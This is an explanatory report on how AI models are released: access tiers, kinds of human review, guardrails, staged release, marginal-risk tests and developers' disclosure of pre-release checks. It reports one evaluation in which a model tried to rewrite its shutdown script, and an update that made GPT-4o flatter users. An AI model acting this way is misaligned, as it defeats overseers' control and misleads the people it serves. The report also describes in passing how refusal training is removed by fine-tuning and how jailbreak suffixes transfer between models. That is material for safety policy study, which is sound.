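# Open-weight and staged AI model releases: public testing, human review of outputs, and the evidence on safety

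## How models are released and who checks them

A large language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set during training and determine what the model writes in reply to a given input. A developer can keep the file on its own servers and let people use the model through an app or a programming interface (API), which makes it a hosted model. If the developer instead publishes the file, anyone can download, run and modify the model, which is then called open-weight. Many people call such models "open source", but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, consider the term an overstatement in many cases, because developers often publish the weights but withhold the training data or the full code.

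People mostly modify a model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on new data. Fine-tuning takes far less data and computing power than the original training. People can fine-tune the same model to write in a law firm's house style or to stop refusing dangerous requests.

According to a common account, open-weight developers publish their models first and let the public test them, while developers of hosted models check carefully before giving people access. In June 2026 the commentary site TensorFeed wrote, about the Chinese developer Z.ai, that the open-weight playbook "ships first, benches later" and relies on the community for the missing evaluations, a freedom it said closed developers did not have. A milder version appears in the headline of CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

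The account has two obvious weaknesses. TensorFeed's complaint was about benchmark scores, which measure what a model can do, not about safety tests. Z.ai also departed from the pattern two months later. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had announced it would hold back the weights of a newer model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks of safety work and give selected security partners access first.

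### The steps of access

Developers rarely release a model in a single step. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) replaced the choice between open and closed with six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. To see who checks a model and when, it helps to follow the steps in the order a developer gives people access, and to ask what the developer still controls at each one.

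| Step | Who can use the model | What the developer can observe | What it can change | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Its own staff | All use on its own machines | Everything, including the weights | The whole model |
| Selected testers | Outsiders invited to look for faults | Their queries and their findings | Everything, before any customer sees it | Each tester's access |
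| Limited preview | Chosen users or organisations doing real work | Their traffic | Weights, filters, terms of use | Access for one user or for all |
| General hosted access | Anyone who signs up | Traffic at scale, including patterns of abuse | The same, often without telling users | Accounts, features or the model |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Customers who train their own version on the provider's servers | Training data and later use | Filters and rules around the customer's version | The customer's version |
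| Downloadable weights | Anyone with the hardware | Only what users report or publish | Only the next version | Its own download page, but no existing copy |

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, puts the critical boundary just before downloadable weights. Once the weights can be downloaded, the developer can no longer update safety filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down.

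A provider that can monitor how its model is used may not do so. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that an API lets a provider monitor requests, limit their rate, check who users are and block them. The paper also lists drawbacks: monitoring raises worries about surveillance, particularly for customers who send confidential material, and a provider with heavy traffic needs the resources to act on what it sees.

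Selected testers are given a model to find its faults, while users in a limited preview are given it to use, though the developer learns from them too. The two are easy to confuse because both involve a short list of outsiders. In one limited preview, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of trusted organisations so that they could prepare their defences before the wider public had a model that good at finding security holes.

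Hosted fine-tuning falls between hosting a model and publishing its weights. The American company Thinking Machines argues in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that hosted fine-tuning offers most of the benefits of openness while letting the provider monitor usage, keep its filters in place and revoke access. The company sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. It concedes that customers can do more harm with a model they can fine-tune than with one they can only query. Solaiman and colleagues write that fine-tuning can override a hosted model's safety training even when the customer means no harm.

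Anyone may download a large open-weight model, but few can run one at home. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at its original precision and full input length takes twelve Nvidia H100 chips, at about $25,000 each. Many people therefore use open-weight models through a company that hosts them. That company, which need not be the developer, can monitor and block its own users, but not people who run the model on their own hardware.

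Not all developers follow these steps in order or complete them all, and some never go beyond general hosted access. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai staff co-wrote with Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety and governance, describes how Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Broader access and the API followed, and Z.ai released the weights last, after finishing its safety evaluations. This approach seems to have been unusual. A Concordia researcher quoted in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory publicly gave safety as its reason for delaying weights.

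Outside testing may also happen too late to affect the release being tested, though it can still inform the next one. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, said that it would run its comparison of hacking abilities on the Chinese model Kimi K3 once the weights were public, according to Import AI (2026).

### What "human review" can mean

The common claim that people check hosted models before release is hard to test because "human review" can mean at least four activities.

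Developers pay people to write example answers or rate the model's answers, then train the model on the results. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese open-weight developer, describes using large amounts of such annotated data. Thousands of people may read outputs this way, but developers use their ratings to shape the model, not to decide whether the finished product is fit for release. A developer that says humans reviewed its model's answers may mean only that people rated them for training.

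Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model behave badly. Before Thinking Machines published its open-weight model Inkling in 2026, it gave four outside organisations early access to red-team it. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules for the model. Handshake AI tested how it treats vulnerable users, on subjects such as suicide and eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Because red-teamers test where they expect faults, their work can show that a fault exists but is a poor guide to how often ordinary users will encounter it.

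Reviewers can estimate how often a model fails by grading a sample of its outputs. They compare each output with a written rule, such as "gives no dosage without a warning", and count the failures. A developer can then compare the failure rate with a limit or with an earlier model's rate. Software can do the same grading, but that is automated scoring rather than human review. Published accounts often leave unclear which method was used. Thinking Machines, for example, describes an evaluation of Inkling with harmful prompts and harmless prompts that resemble them in 17 languages, but doesn't say whether people or programs judged the answers.

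The person or committee that approves a release may never read any of the model's outputs. DeepSeek now has an ethics committee of at least seven members, drawn from management and from its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. DeepSeek needs the committee's approval before it publishes the weights of any model that matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight model in a risk area (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). Most developers reveal far less, and Solaiman and colleagues found that companies rarely, if ever, share how they reach release decisions.

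Red-teaming, grading and the release decision are the only checks before release. They depend on each other, because a committee has little basis for a decision without test results, and red-teamers can't hold back a model unless their findings reach someone with the authority to do so.

### Openness and review are separate questions

Both open-weight and hosted models have been released with and without a documented prior review. Among open-weight models, Inkling had one and DeepSeek's V3.2 did not. Transformer complained in *The problem with DeepSeek* that outsiders could not tell whether the company had tested V3.2 for safety at all. Among hosted models, Claude Mythos Preview had a documented review and xAI's Grok 4 did not.

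| | Published a review | Published no review at release |
|---|---|---|
| **Open-weight** | Inkling: internal tests, four outside red teams, and tests with refusals removed | DeepSeek V3.2: no sign, according to Transformer, of whether safety tests took place |
| **Hosted** | Claude Mythos Preview: Anthropic reported its hacking abilities and limited access | Grok 4: launched in July 2025 without a safety report |

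Developers with no testing reported in the right-hand column may still have tested their models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that OpenAI evaluated its open-weight gpt-oss before releasing it in 2025, and that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations. Those two companies may also have judged their models safe, but the public had to take their word for it. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta, which has a safety framework, released its most advanced open-weight series in 2025 with no public assessment against that framework.

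A place in the left-hand column also proves little, because a check can find nothing, or find something that changes neither the model nor the release. After the checks on Inkling, Thinking Machines concluded that the model's marginal risk (the risk a release adds to what existing models already allow) was not likely to be material, and the release went ahead. The company chose the testers and summarised their findings itself, which is normal practice and a reason for some caution. A finding did change the release of Claude Mythos Preview, which Zhang cites as a case in which a developer withheld a model from the public because of what it could do in cybersecurity.

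### Why published weights cannot come back

Developers have two main ways to stop a model from answering harmful requests. Refusal training changes the model's weights so that the model itself declines. A guardrail is a separate program that reads users' inputs or the model's outputs and blocks whatever looks dangerous. A hosted model usually has both, but the guardrail isn't part of the weights that people download.

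Guardrails are separate from a model's weights. DeepSeek runs its guardrails on its own servers, so a person who downloads a DeepSeek model does not get them. A developer can publish a guardrail alongside its weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such filters trivial for a downloader to disable.

The gap can be large. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate one of its models, and Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that DeepSeek neither reviewed nor vetoed the findings. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. This is one behaviour in one evaluation, but the hosted version and the downloaded weights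 are plainly not equally safe, even though the model is the same.

Refusal training remains in a released model because it is part of the weights. Tse and colleagues describe safety training as the only mitigation that still applies after release, but they explain that a small number of harmful training examples can undo it. Users don't all need the skill to do this themselves, because one competent team can remove the refusals and post the altered copy for anyone to download. Thinking Machines therefore does not count refusals as a lasting safeguard for an open-weight model.

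A developer can publish the weights of a hosted model at any time but cannot take them back afterwards. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluation found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. If the same fault had turned up in the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have forced them to. In a similar case, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 turned out after its release to be able to produce sexual abuse images of children. It eventually came down from its official page, but Transformer reports that copies still circulate widely.

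An advantage of published weights is that they stay fixed, so a researcher who finds a fault can be sure that others can examine exactly the same model. Providers of hosted models can replace them without notice, as Solaiman and colleagues point out, and a review may then describe a version that is no longer in use. With open weights, the uncertainty is about how users have altered their copies.

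A check before publication therefore has to cover more than the model as the developer would serve it. Tse and colleagues want developers to judge an open-weight model by the most a well-resourced downloader could get out of it through fine-tuning. Thinking Machines tried this with Inkling by training versions that comply with harmful requests and then testing them. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for publishing its weights. It also requires the company to test the model again with the guardrails off before releasing any weights.

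## The arguments for many testers and for gradual release

Supporters of open weights and of staged release both want people to find a model's faults before those faults do serious harm. Open-weight supporters trust a large, uncontrolled public to find them, while supporters of staged release want to learn as much as possible before the developer publishes something it cannot take back.

### From many testers to a safer model

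The argument for many testers comes from open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Linus's law, named after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, holds that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) applies the idea to AI, claiming that a broad community can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and improve it over time. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, contrast this with a closed model, whose owner decides who may test it and often keeps the findings private.

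The public can make a model safer in this way only if more people examine it than the developer could hire, and if they find and report faults that the developer missed. The developer then has to produce a fix, and users have to adopt it.

Publishing a model's weights doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine them, and a model with few users will get few testers. Some doubt that Linus's law ever held, even for software. Open Source Security's *given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow* (2026) suggests that much open-source code was good because its authors worried that somebody might read it. If so, openness could help even when few people look, because a developer that expects outsiders to test its model has a reason to test it first.

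Outsiders will probably find things that developers miss. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points to earlier digital technologies, where scrutiny by the groups that suffered most from a fault revealed problems the makers had overlooked. People also discover some of a model's abilities only months after release, when they try a new kind of prompt or connect the model to other software.

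More testers do not always find more problems, though. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) describes an early trial in which OpenAI offered $20,000 in API credits for reports of safety failures in ChatGPT. OpenAI received more than 1,500 submissions but noted few discoveries beyond what its own red-teamers had found. This was a small trial on a hosted model, so it is weak evidence about open weights.

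*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University study, pointed out that people who adapt a model and find a fault have no automatic way of telling its developer. It recommended public lists of reported problems, partly because similar complaints from several products can reveal that the fault lies in the shared model. Kapoor and colleagues note that open-weight developers generally lack usage logs, so these developers need such reports most. But people who find a way to misuse a model have a strong reason not to report it.

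### How many uses it takes to find a rare fault

Suppose a fault appears in a share p of all uses, and each use is independent of the others. The chance that the fault does not appear is 1 − p in one use and (1 − p)^n in n uses, so the chance that it appears at least once in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The middle column below shows this chance for a fault that appears once in 10,000 uses.

| Independent uses (n) | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 fault at least once | Highest failure rate still plausible after n uses without a failure (about 3/n) |
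|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1 in 333 |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 1 in 3,333 |
| 30,000 | 95.0% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 1 in 33,333 |

A test team that makes 1,000 attempts will probably miss a fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses, but a model used a million times a day will produce it about 100 times a day. This is the best argument for large numbers of testers, and it applies equally to a popular hosted model.

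The right-hand column shows what a tester can conclude after finding no failures. If the failure rate p is small, the chance of n uses without a failure is close to e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So after n trials without a failure, a tester can rule out failure rates above roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. For example, a thousand answers without a failure are compatible with a rate of three failures per thousand, which would mean 3,000 failures a day at a million daily uses.

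Real testers' attempts are not independent, because testers copy one another's prompts, write mostly in a few languages and try tricks that already worked on other models. As a result, 100,000 attempts may contain far fewer different ones. For example, a fault might appear in one in 100 conversations in Swahili and never in English. If one in 100 of a service's conversations were in Swahili, the fault's overall rate would be 1 in 10,000. No number of testers writing only in English would find it, but 300 conversations in Swahili would have a 95% chance of revealing it.

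People must also recognise a fault when they see it. If only one in 100 of those who meet the 1-in-10,000 fault notices and reports it, the developer receives an average of one report per million uses. The chance of at least one report from 100,000 uses then drops back to 9.5%. The formula also applies only to faults that people meet by chance. Red-teamers and attackers search on purpose, and either may find in an afternoon a fault that ordinary users would rarely meet.

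The absence of widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models so far is weak evidence that they are safe. Özcan and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence of safety at all, which goes slightly too far. But by the 3/n rule, even a hundred comparable releases without a catastrophe would be consistent with a 3% chance of one at each release. The actual releases aren't comparable either, because newer models can do more.

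### Finding a fault is not fixing it

In open-source software, the person who finds a bug can often trace it to particular lines of code and submit a fix, which the project can merge for everyone. Nobel and colleagues explain that this does not work with model weights because, without the training data, an outsider can see that a model overuses the word "delve" but can only guess why. Outsiders can fine-tune their own copies or add a filter, but a lasting fix usually has to come from the original developer. Even the developer may be unable to provide one, because nobody fully understands how these models work internally and some faults come from patterns throughout the training data.

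A fix to a hosted model reaches every user, but Tse and colleagues stress that downloaded copies get a fix only if their owners choose to adopt it. If many products are built on the same few open models, one unrepaired flaw can make them all fail in similar ways.

People often fail to install ordinary software updates because they don't know their version is out of date or because the new one conflicts with something else they run. Seger and colleagues add that users have less incentive to update models, because a safety patch often removes something the model could do, whereas a software patch usually improves the program. Criminals and people who use an image generator to make nude art both have a reason to keep the old version.

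Publishing a fault can therefore help attackers more than defenders. Seger and colleagues take up an analysis by the researchers Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, according to which the balance depends on

- whether attackers or defenders would have obtained the knowledge anyway;
- how well each side can use it;
- how many more people will work on defences;
- whether a good fix exists;
- how cheaply the fix can spread.

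Large models do badly on the last two, where software does well. Seger and colleagues conclude that openness favours attackers more in AI than in software, but they call this tentative because the balance differs from model to model.

Public testing can be useful even when nobody repairs the copy being tested. Researchers used the open-weight models Vicuna and Llama 2 to develop strings of characters that made a model comply with a request when added to it, and the same strings worked on hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. This gave attackers a method, but it also alerted providers to the weakness. Thinking Machines credits open weights for much of what researchers know about how shallow refusal training is, including the finding that a single direction in a model's internal activity can control whether it refuses. Many testers are more likely to improve the next generation of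 models than to repair the one they are testing.

### The argument for stages

OpenAI gave the original reasoning for staged release in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), which accompanied its language model GPT-2. Releasing smaller versions first would leave time to analyze risks, and the findings would guide decisions about larger versions. Developers today more often widen access to a single model gradually, but for much the same reasons. They can learn about the model before taking a step they cannot reverse, and defenders have time to prepare.

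A simple calculation illustrates the value of learning from a preliminary stage. Suppose a release brings a benefit B, but with probability q the model has a fault that would cause harm H. A preliminary stage causes a loss c through delay and reveals the fault, if it exists, with probability d. If the developer cancels the release whenever the fault is found, the stage improves the expected outcome by q × d × (H − B) − c. With invented values of B = 20, H = 1,000, q = 2% and d = 50%, the gain before subtracting c is 9.8, almost half the benefit of release.

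A stage only adds delay if it can't detect the fault or if the developer would go ahead regardless of the result. The harm H is also larger for public weights than for a hosted model with the same fault, because the provider of a hosted model can stop the harm partway. Stages are therefore most valuable just before weights become public. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends hosted access first for this reason.

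A hosted stage can also show that a model should stay hosted. Seger and colleagues argue that if the provider needs many filters to limit misuse, that is a strong sign that people will misuse the open weights, since anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filters.

In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (2022), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues proposed releasing a model first to trusted colleagues, then to approved applicants and finally to the public. Access would widen only after the model had passed a safety standard and researchers had enough time to analyse it.

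The 2026 proposal from Thinking Machines gives each kind of access a purpose:

- Defenders get early access through an API, to find weaknesses and patch their systems, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing.
- Vetted defenders can also fine-tune the model, to build tools that detect or block attacks.
- Vetted safety researchers can examine the model's inner workings under controlled conditions.
- The public gets monitored access before the weights appear, so that the company can see how people try to misuse the model while it can still stop them.

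At each stage, Thinking Machines would choose the most open release that the evidence supports, considering both the model and society's defences. Open weights are therefore not an automatic last step, though a model held back today could become safe to publish later. The company does not specify what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, which findings should pause the process, or how to measure whether society is ready. Without those details, outsiders could not tell whether the company made a decision out of caution or convenience.

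The benefit to defenders is also uncertain. Extra weeks help only if people use them to patch systems, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that many measures to build resilience are at an early stage or lack systematic evaluation.

### Objections to stages

Delaying a release makes people who would benefit from the model wait longer and gives competitors time to take customers. Seger and colleagues see industry-wide regulation as a way to remove the competitive disadvantage, though people would still have to wait. Thinking Machines accepts that stages must move fast, since lessons about defence go out of date as models improve. A developer whose model is far ahead has the most need for a long stage, but may also lose the most by waiting.

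A developer that picks its own early testers can favour friendly organisations or choose auditors who are unlikely to embarrass it, and testers may soften their reports for fear of losing access. The 2021 Stanford study proposed that an independent "staged release board" or government auditors decide who gets early access. Such a board could bring in people from many disciplines and parts of society, and testers would not depend on the company's goodwill.

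Liang and colleagues later proposed a related board for researchers who want access to a model. At least three reviewers, one of them the developer, would assess each proposal, and the board would make a recommendation. The developer would keep the final say, but the public would know when it had overruled the board. This would mainly put pressure on developers that care about their reputation. A board with power over early access would be stronger, but it too would need independent members with technical knowledge, and many of the people who know these models best work for the companies that make them.

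Even well-chosen early users differ from the public. Security firms will look for security holes and are unlikely to notice how a model talks to a lonely teenager, just as English-speaking testers miss a fault in Swahili. Vetted users are also the least likely to attempt fraud. Monitored public access partly solves this, but results gathered with guardrails in place are a poor guide to how the model's weights will behave without them.

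The objection that troubles developers most is that rivals may release anyway. If an equally capable model is already available for download, holding one back prevents little harm and mainly loses its developer users. This objection is strong when a comparable rival model already exists. It is much weaker when the rival's release is only predicted, because every developer can predict the same of the others, and then all of them release early. Liang and colleagues wanted shared norms partly for this reason, since one careless developer can cause harm that the others' caution does not prevent.

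### Openness by default and marginal risk

Many people think the burden of proof should rest on those who want to restrict a model, rather than on the developer that wants to publish it, where it has rested so far. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that governments should permit powerful open models unless they pose an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure can reduce. It reasons that nobody would accept limits on speech or electricity because of speculative harm, and that AI, as a general-purpose technology, deserves the same treatment.

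Restricting release also has drawbacks. If only hosted models are highly capable, businesses and public bodies must rent them from a few companies, send those companies their data and trust what they say about safety. Open weights let a hospital keep patient records on its own machines, and they let more people decide what a model may do. Others besides the developer can also prevent harm. Banks can block fraudulent payments, and companies that make DNA to order can screen requests.

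Open weights can also strengthen defence. According to the Linux Foundation, Hugging Face, which hosts open models, could not use closed models to respond to a cyberattack and relied on open ones to analyse and repair the damage. In July 2026 the Foundation joined an industry letter supporting open weights. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* lists Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Meta among the letter's more than a hundred backers, while Anthropic, which did not sign, supported open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities". Many backers stand to profit from wider use of open models, which is a reason to check their claims.

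The case for default openness does not require anyone to believe that open models are harmless. It requires a comparison, which Kapoor and colleagues set out as a test of marginal risk in six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
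5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The test helps avoid two common mistakes. One is overestimating the risk a model adds by explaining something dangerous when the same explanation is on Wikipedia. The other is assuming that a hosted model is safer, even though users can also get around a provider's safeguards. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six of the studies incomplete. Those studies could still be right about the danger, but they had not shown that open models increased it.

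Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk from sexual images made without a person's consent, because open image generators can be fine-tuned on a specific person and run on a phone or laptop. They found little marginal risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities, but that assessment dates from early 2024 and needs redoing. By April 2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a hosted model, had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. It would therefore be much harder to show that releasing an open model of similar ability adds little risk.

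Kapoor and colleagues say that their test is not enough on its own to settle a release decision. It does not compare risks with benefits, and it covers only threats that somebody has already thought of. The second limit matters for staged release because one of the main reasons to release a model in stages is to discover unexpected problems.

The choice of baseline is another problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that companies use marginal risk inconsistently and have no common baseline, while competition encourages them to compare their models with one another's. Thinking Machines, for example, compared Inkling with existing open-weight models. If each new model adds only 5% to the risk from the one before, every release looks acceptable, but after 20 releases the risk is more than two and a half times what it was. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025)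 calls this the "boiling frog" problem, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparison with a developer's previous open release as a "slippery slope".

One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed, for instance at what a person could do with a web search and no AI. Tse and colleagues keep the comparison with existing models but want developers to review regularly whether the accumulated risk justifies a stricter limit. A fixed baseline shows how far the total risk has risen, but it can also attribute harm to a new model that people could already do with an older one. A developer therefore also needs the comparison with existing models, to see how much difference its own decision would make.

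## What developers disclose about their checks before release

Outsiders learn about most pre-release checks from what the developer publishes. The fullest of these documents is the system card, which reports on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Some developers instead publish a shorter model card, or include a few lines about safety in a technical report on how they built the model. Several research groups have read these documents for many models and counted what they contain.

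### Open-weight models

In May 2026 the American research organisation RAND published one of the broadest reviews of open-weight models, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). It covers 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026. A family is a group of related models, such as different sizes of the same model. The researchers argue that existing evaluation practices, which mostly suit hosted models, miss risks specific to open weights, and they propose "proportional evaluation" (PE) approaches for open-weight models. When they compared current practice with the approaches numbered PE1 to PE4, only one family met all of them and most met none.

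At most 17 of the 37 families met some but not all of the four, since "most" means at least 19. This doesn't mean that most developers skipped safety testing. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), an OpenAI paper, notes that developers of recent open-weight models estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. A developer can do this carefully and still learn nothing about a copy that someone has modified to stop refusing.

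Casper and colleagues chose models by popularity, whereas a count of families gives an obscure model the same weight as one with millions of downloads. They took the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads among those that released general-purpose models in 2025, and picked the most downloaded model or family from each. They then searched the documentation for each model or family for five kinds of safeguard that are particularly important for open-weight models. For each safeguard, they recorded whether they found nothing, one to three sentences, a paragraph, or a dedicated section or paper.

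| Safeguard | Models whose documents mention it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Choosing or filtering training data for safety | 6 |
| Training the model to resist later tampering | 0 |
| Testing what happens when someone tampers with the model | 1 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Tracing copies and altered versions | 0 |

Only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with tampering tests. The ten included models from Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, IBM, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, so Chinese developers were not the only ones that disclosed little. The table leaves out ordinary safety tests and separate filter models, such as those from Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA, so it doesn't cover all of the developers' safety work. The two reviews are also not fully independent, because Stephen Casper worked on both.

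The documents on gpt-oss are much more detailed than usual, and readers can follow the check through to the release decision. OpenAI fine-tuned the model for harm to see how dangerous it could become in biology and cybersecurity, and wrote that the results contributed to its decision to release. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and published its own account (METR, 2025). It said that the experiments covered two of the three risk categories in OpenAI's safety framework, and that it had not judged the merits of releasing the weights. In the model card, OpenAI lists recommendations it received, including those it did not adopt.

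### Nine flagship models compared

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) can be used to compare open-weight and hosted models. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded it. The evidence on risk assessment is more useful here than the overall grades, which also cover matters such as military work and whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence.

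| Flagship model | Access | Published tests for dangerous capabilities | Outside testing before release | Risk assessment grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Hosted | Yes | UK AI Security Institute | C+ |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Hosted | Yes | Five named organisations and further red-teamers | C+ |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Hosted | Yes | Three named organisations | C+ |
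| Muse Spark (Meta) | Hosted | Yes | Eight named organisations | D+ |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | Hosted | Some | None specified | D- |
| Qwen 3.5 Max (Alibaba) | Hosted | None found | None found | F |
| DeepSeek V4 | Open-weight | None found | None found | F |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | Open-weight | None found | Z.ai said it commissioned none | F |
| Mistral Large 3 | Open-weight | None found | None found | F |

What companies disclosed about these flagships fits the common belief that hosted models get more checking. Five of the six hosted models came with at least some published tests for dangerous capabilities, and none of the three open-weight models did. Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in real software, but the institute did not count this as risk assessment. Anthropic used the same benchmark in its cyber risk testing, so a score can be used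 either to promote a model or to assess its risk.

The gap may depend more on the company than on whether the weights are open. All five developers that published tests of hosted models are American, while the three open-weight flagships come from China and France. Alibaba's hosted model came with no more disclosure than those three, and OpenAI documented its open-weight gpt-oss in detail. Google, which makes both kinds of model, named outside testers for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Casper and colleagues found no mention of tampering tests for its open-weight Gemma 3. Gemma is smaller and less capable, which may justify less testing, though it is unclear whether that was Google's reason.

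Some of the grades are also outdated because the evidence predates Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3, Concordia AI's assessment of a later DeepSeek V4 version, and DeepSeek's December 2026 policy.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI all describe testing versions of their hosted models with refusals reduced or removed. Such tests would be even more useful for open-weight models, but among the ten popular ones, only gpt-oss came with a comparable test.

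*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a broader survey of disclosure by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The flagship models it scored are older, and the indicators cover much more than testing, so a company's total is a poor guide to its checks before release. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports an overall decline in transparency. However, CRFM had also made several indicators stricter, so lower scores need not mean that companies disclosed less.

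In Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted their own reports and the Stanford team wrote the other six. Three of the five companies with open-weight flagship models submitted reports (IBM, Meta and AI21 Labs), as did four of the eight with hosted flagships. In this small sample, the two groups were about equally willing to answer questions. Willingness also varies with who is asking. Anthropic left its report to the Stanford team but answered the Future of Life Institute's survey.

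### What readers learn about human review

Developers rarely disclose everything a reader needs to judge a human review, even in documents that run to hundreds of pages. The reader needs to know how many people took part, who they were, how many outputs they read, how long they had, and whether a bad finding could have stopped the release.

System cards often mention human experts who did not review the model's outputs. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI had 19 people with doctorates take one test of laboratory knowledge and 12 take another, which gave it a human baseline to compare with the model's scores. When Google tested whether Gemini could manipulate people's beliefs, the humans were the subjects of the experiment. Both kinds of study are useful, but in neither did people check a sample of outputs and decide whether they were acceptable.

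Anthropic reports that nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probed Opus 4.7 for help with known weapons. They used written rubrics to score how much the model would help and whether its plans were feasible. They found it good at combining published knowledge, weak at anything that needed a new approach, and overconfident about whether steps would work. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison of nine flagship models, the Opus 4.7 entry is the only one that gives the number of red-teamers, and no entry gives the number of outputs that people read.

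Companies disclose more about which organisations tested a model than about what those organisations did. OpenAI and Google each told the institute that the longest continuous access any outside tester had before release was between two and three weeks. Other testers may have had only days. Meta named eight organisations for Muse Spark but did not say whether they were financially independent or free to publish.

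Testing "before release" can also happen at different stages. OpenAI completed its outside testing of GPT-5.5 after its staff had begun using the model widely, whereas Meta finished testing Muse Spark before broad internal use. Both tested before the public had access, but only Meta's testers could have caught a fault before it affected many employees.

None of the nine companies reported an independent expert review of its dangerous-capability tests. Outside testers typically run their own tests, which can reveal a fault but don't establish whether the company's tests were sound. METR's review of the gpt-oss method came closer to assessing a company's own tests, but the index doesn't cover gpt-oss, an open-weight model, because it was not OpenAI's flagship.

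The institute also found no controlled trials measuring how much these nine models help people cause harm, although Anthropic had run such trials on the earlier Opus 4.6. These trials compare people with and without access to the model, so they can reveal help that a benchmark score doesn't show.

Companies' general safety frameworks, which describe how they intend to manage risks, don't provide the missing details. The Future of Life Institute (2025) scored five companies' frameworks on their coverage of open-ended red-teaming, a search for dangers that nobody had listed in advance. The criteria covered the method, the testers' expertise and whether they had enough time and resources. OpenAI scored 3%, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored zero. The companies may have done such red-teaming anyway, but a reader could not learn from their frameworks what an adequate search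 would involve.

Developers also disclose little about whether testers can block a release. Reviewers for the 2026 index criticised OpenAI because its leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives, and they found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed risk threshold to a release decision.

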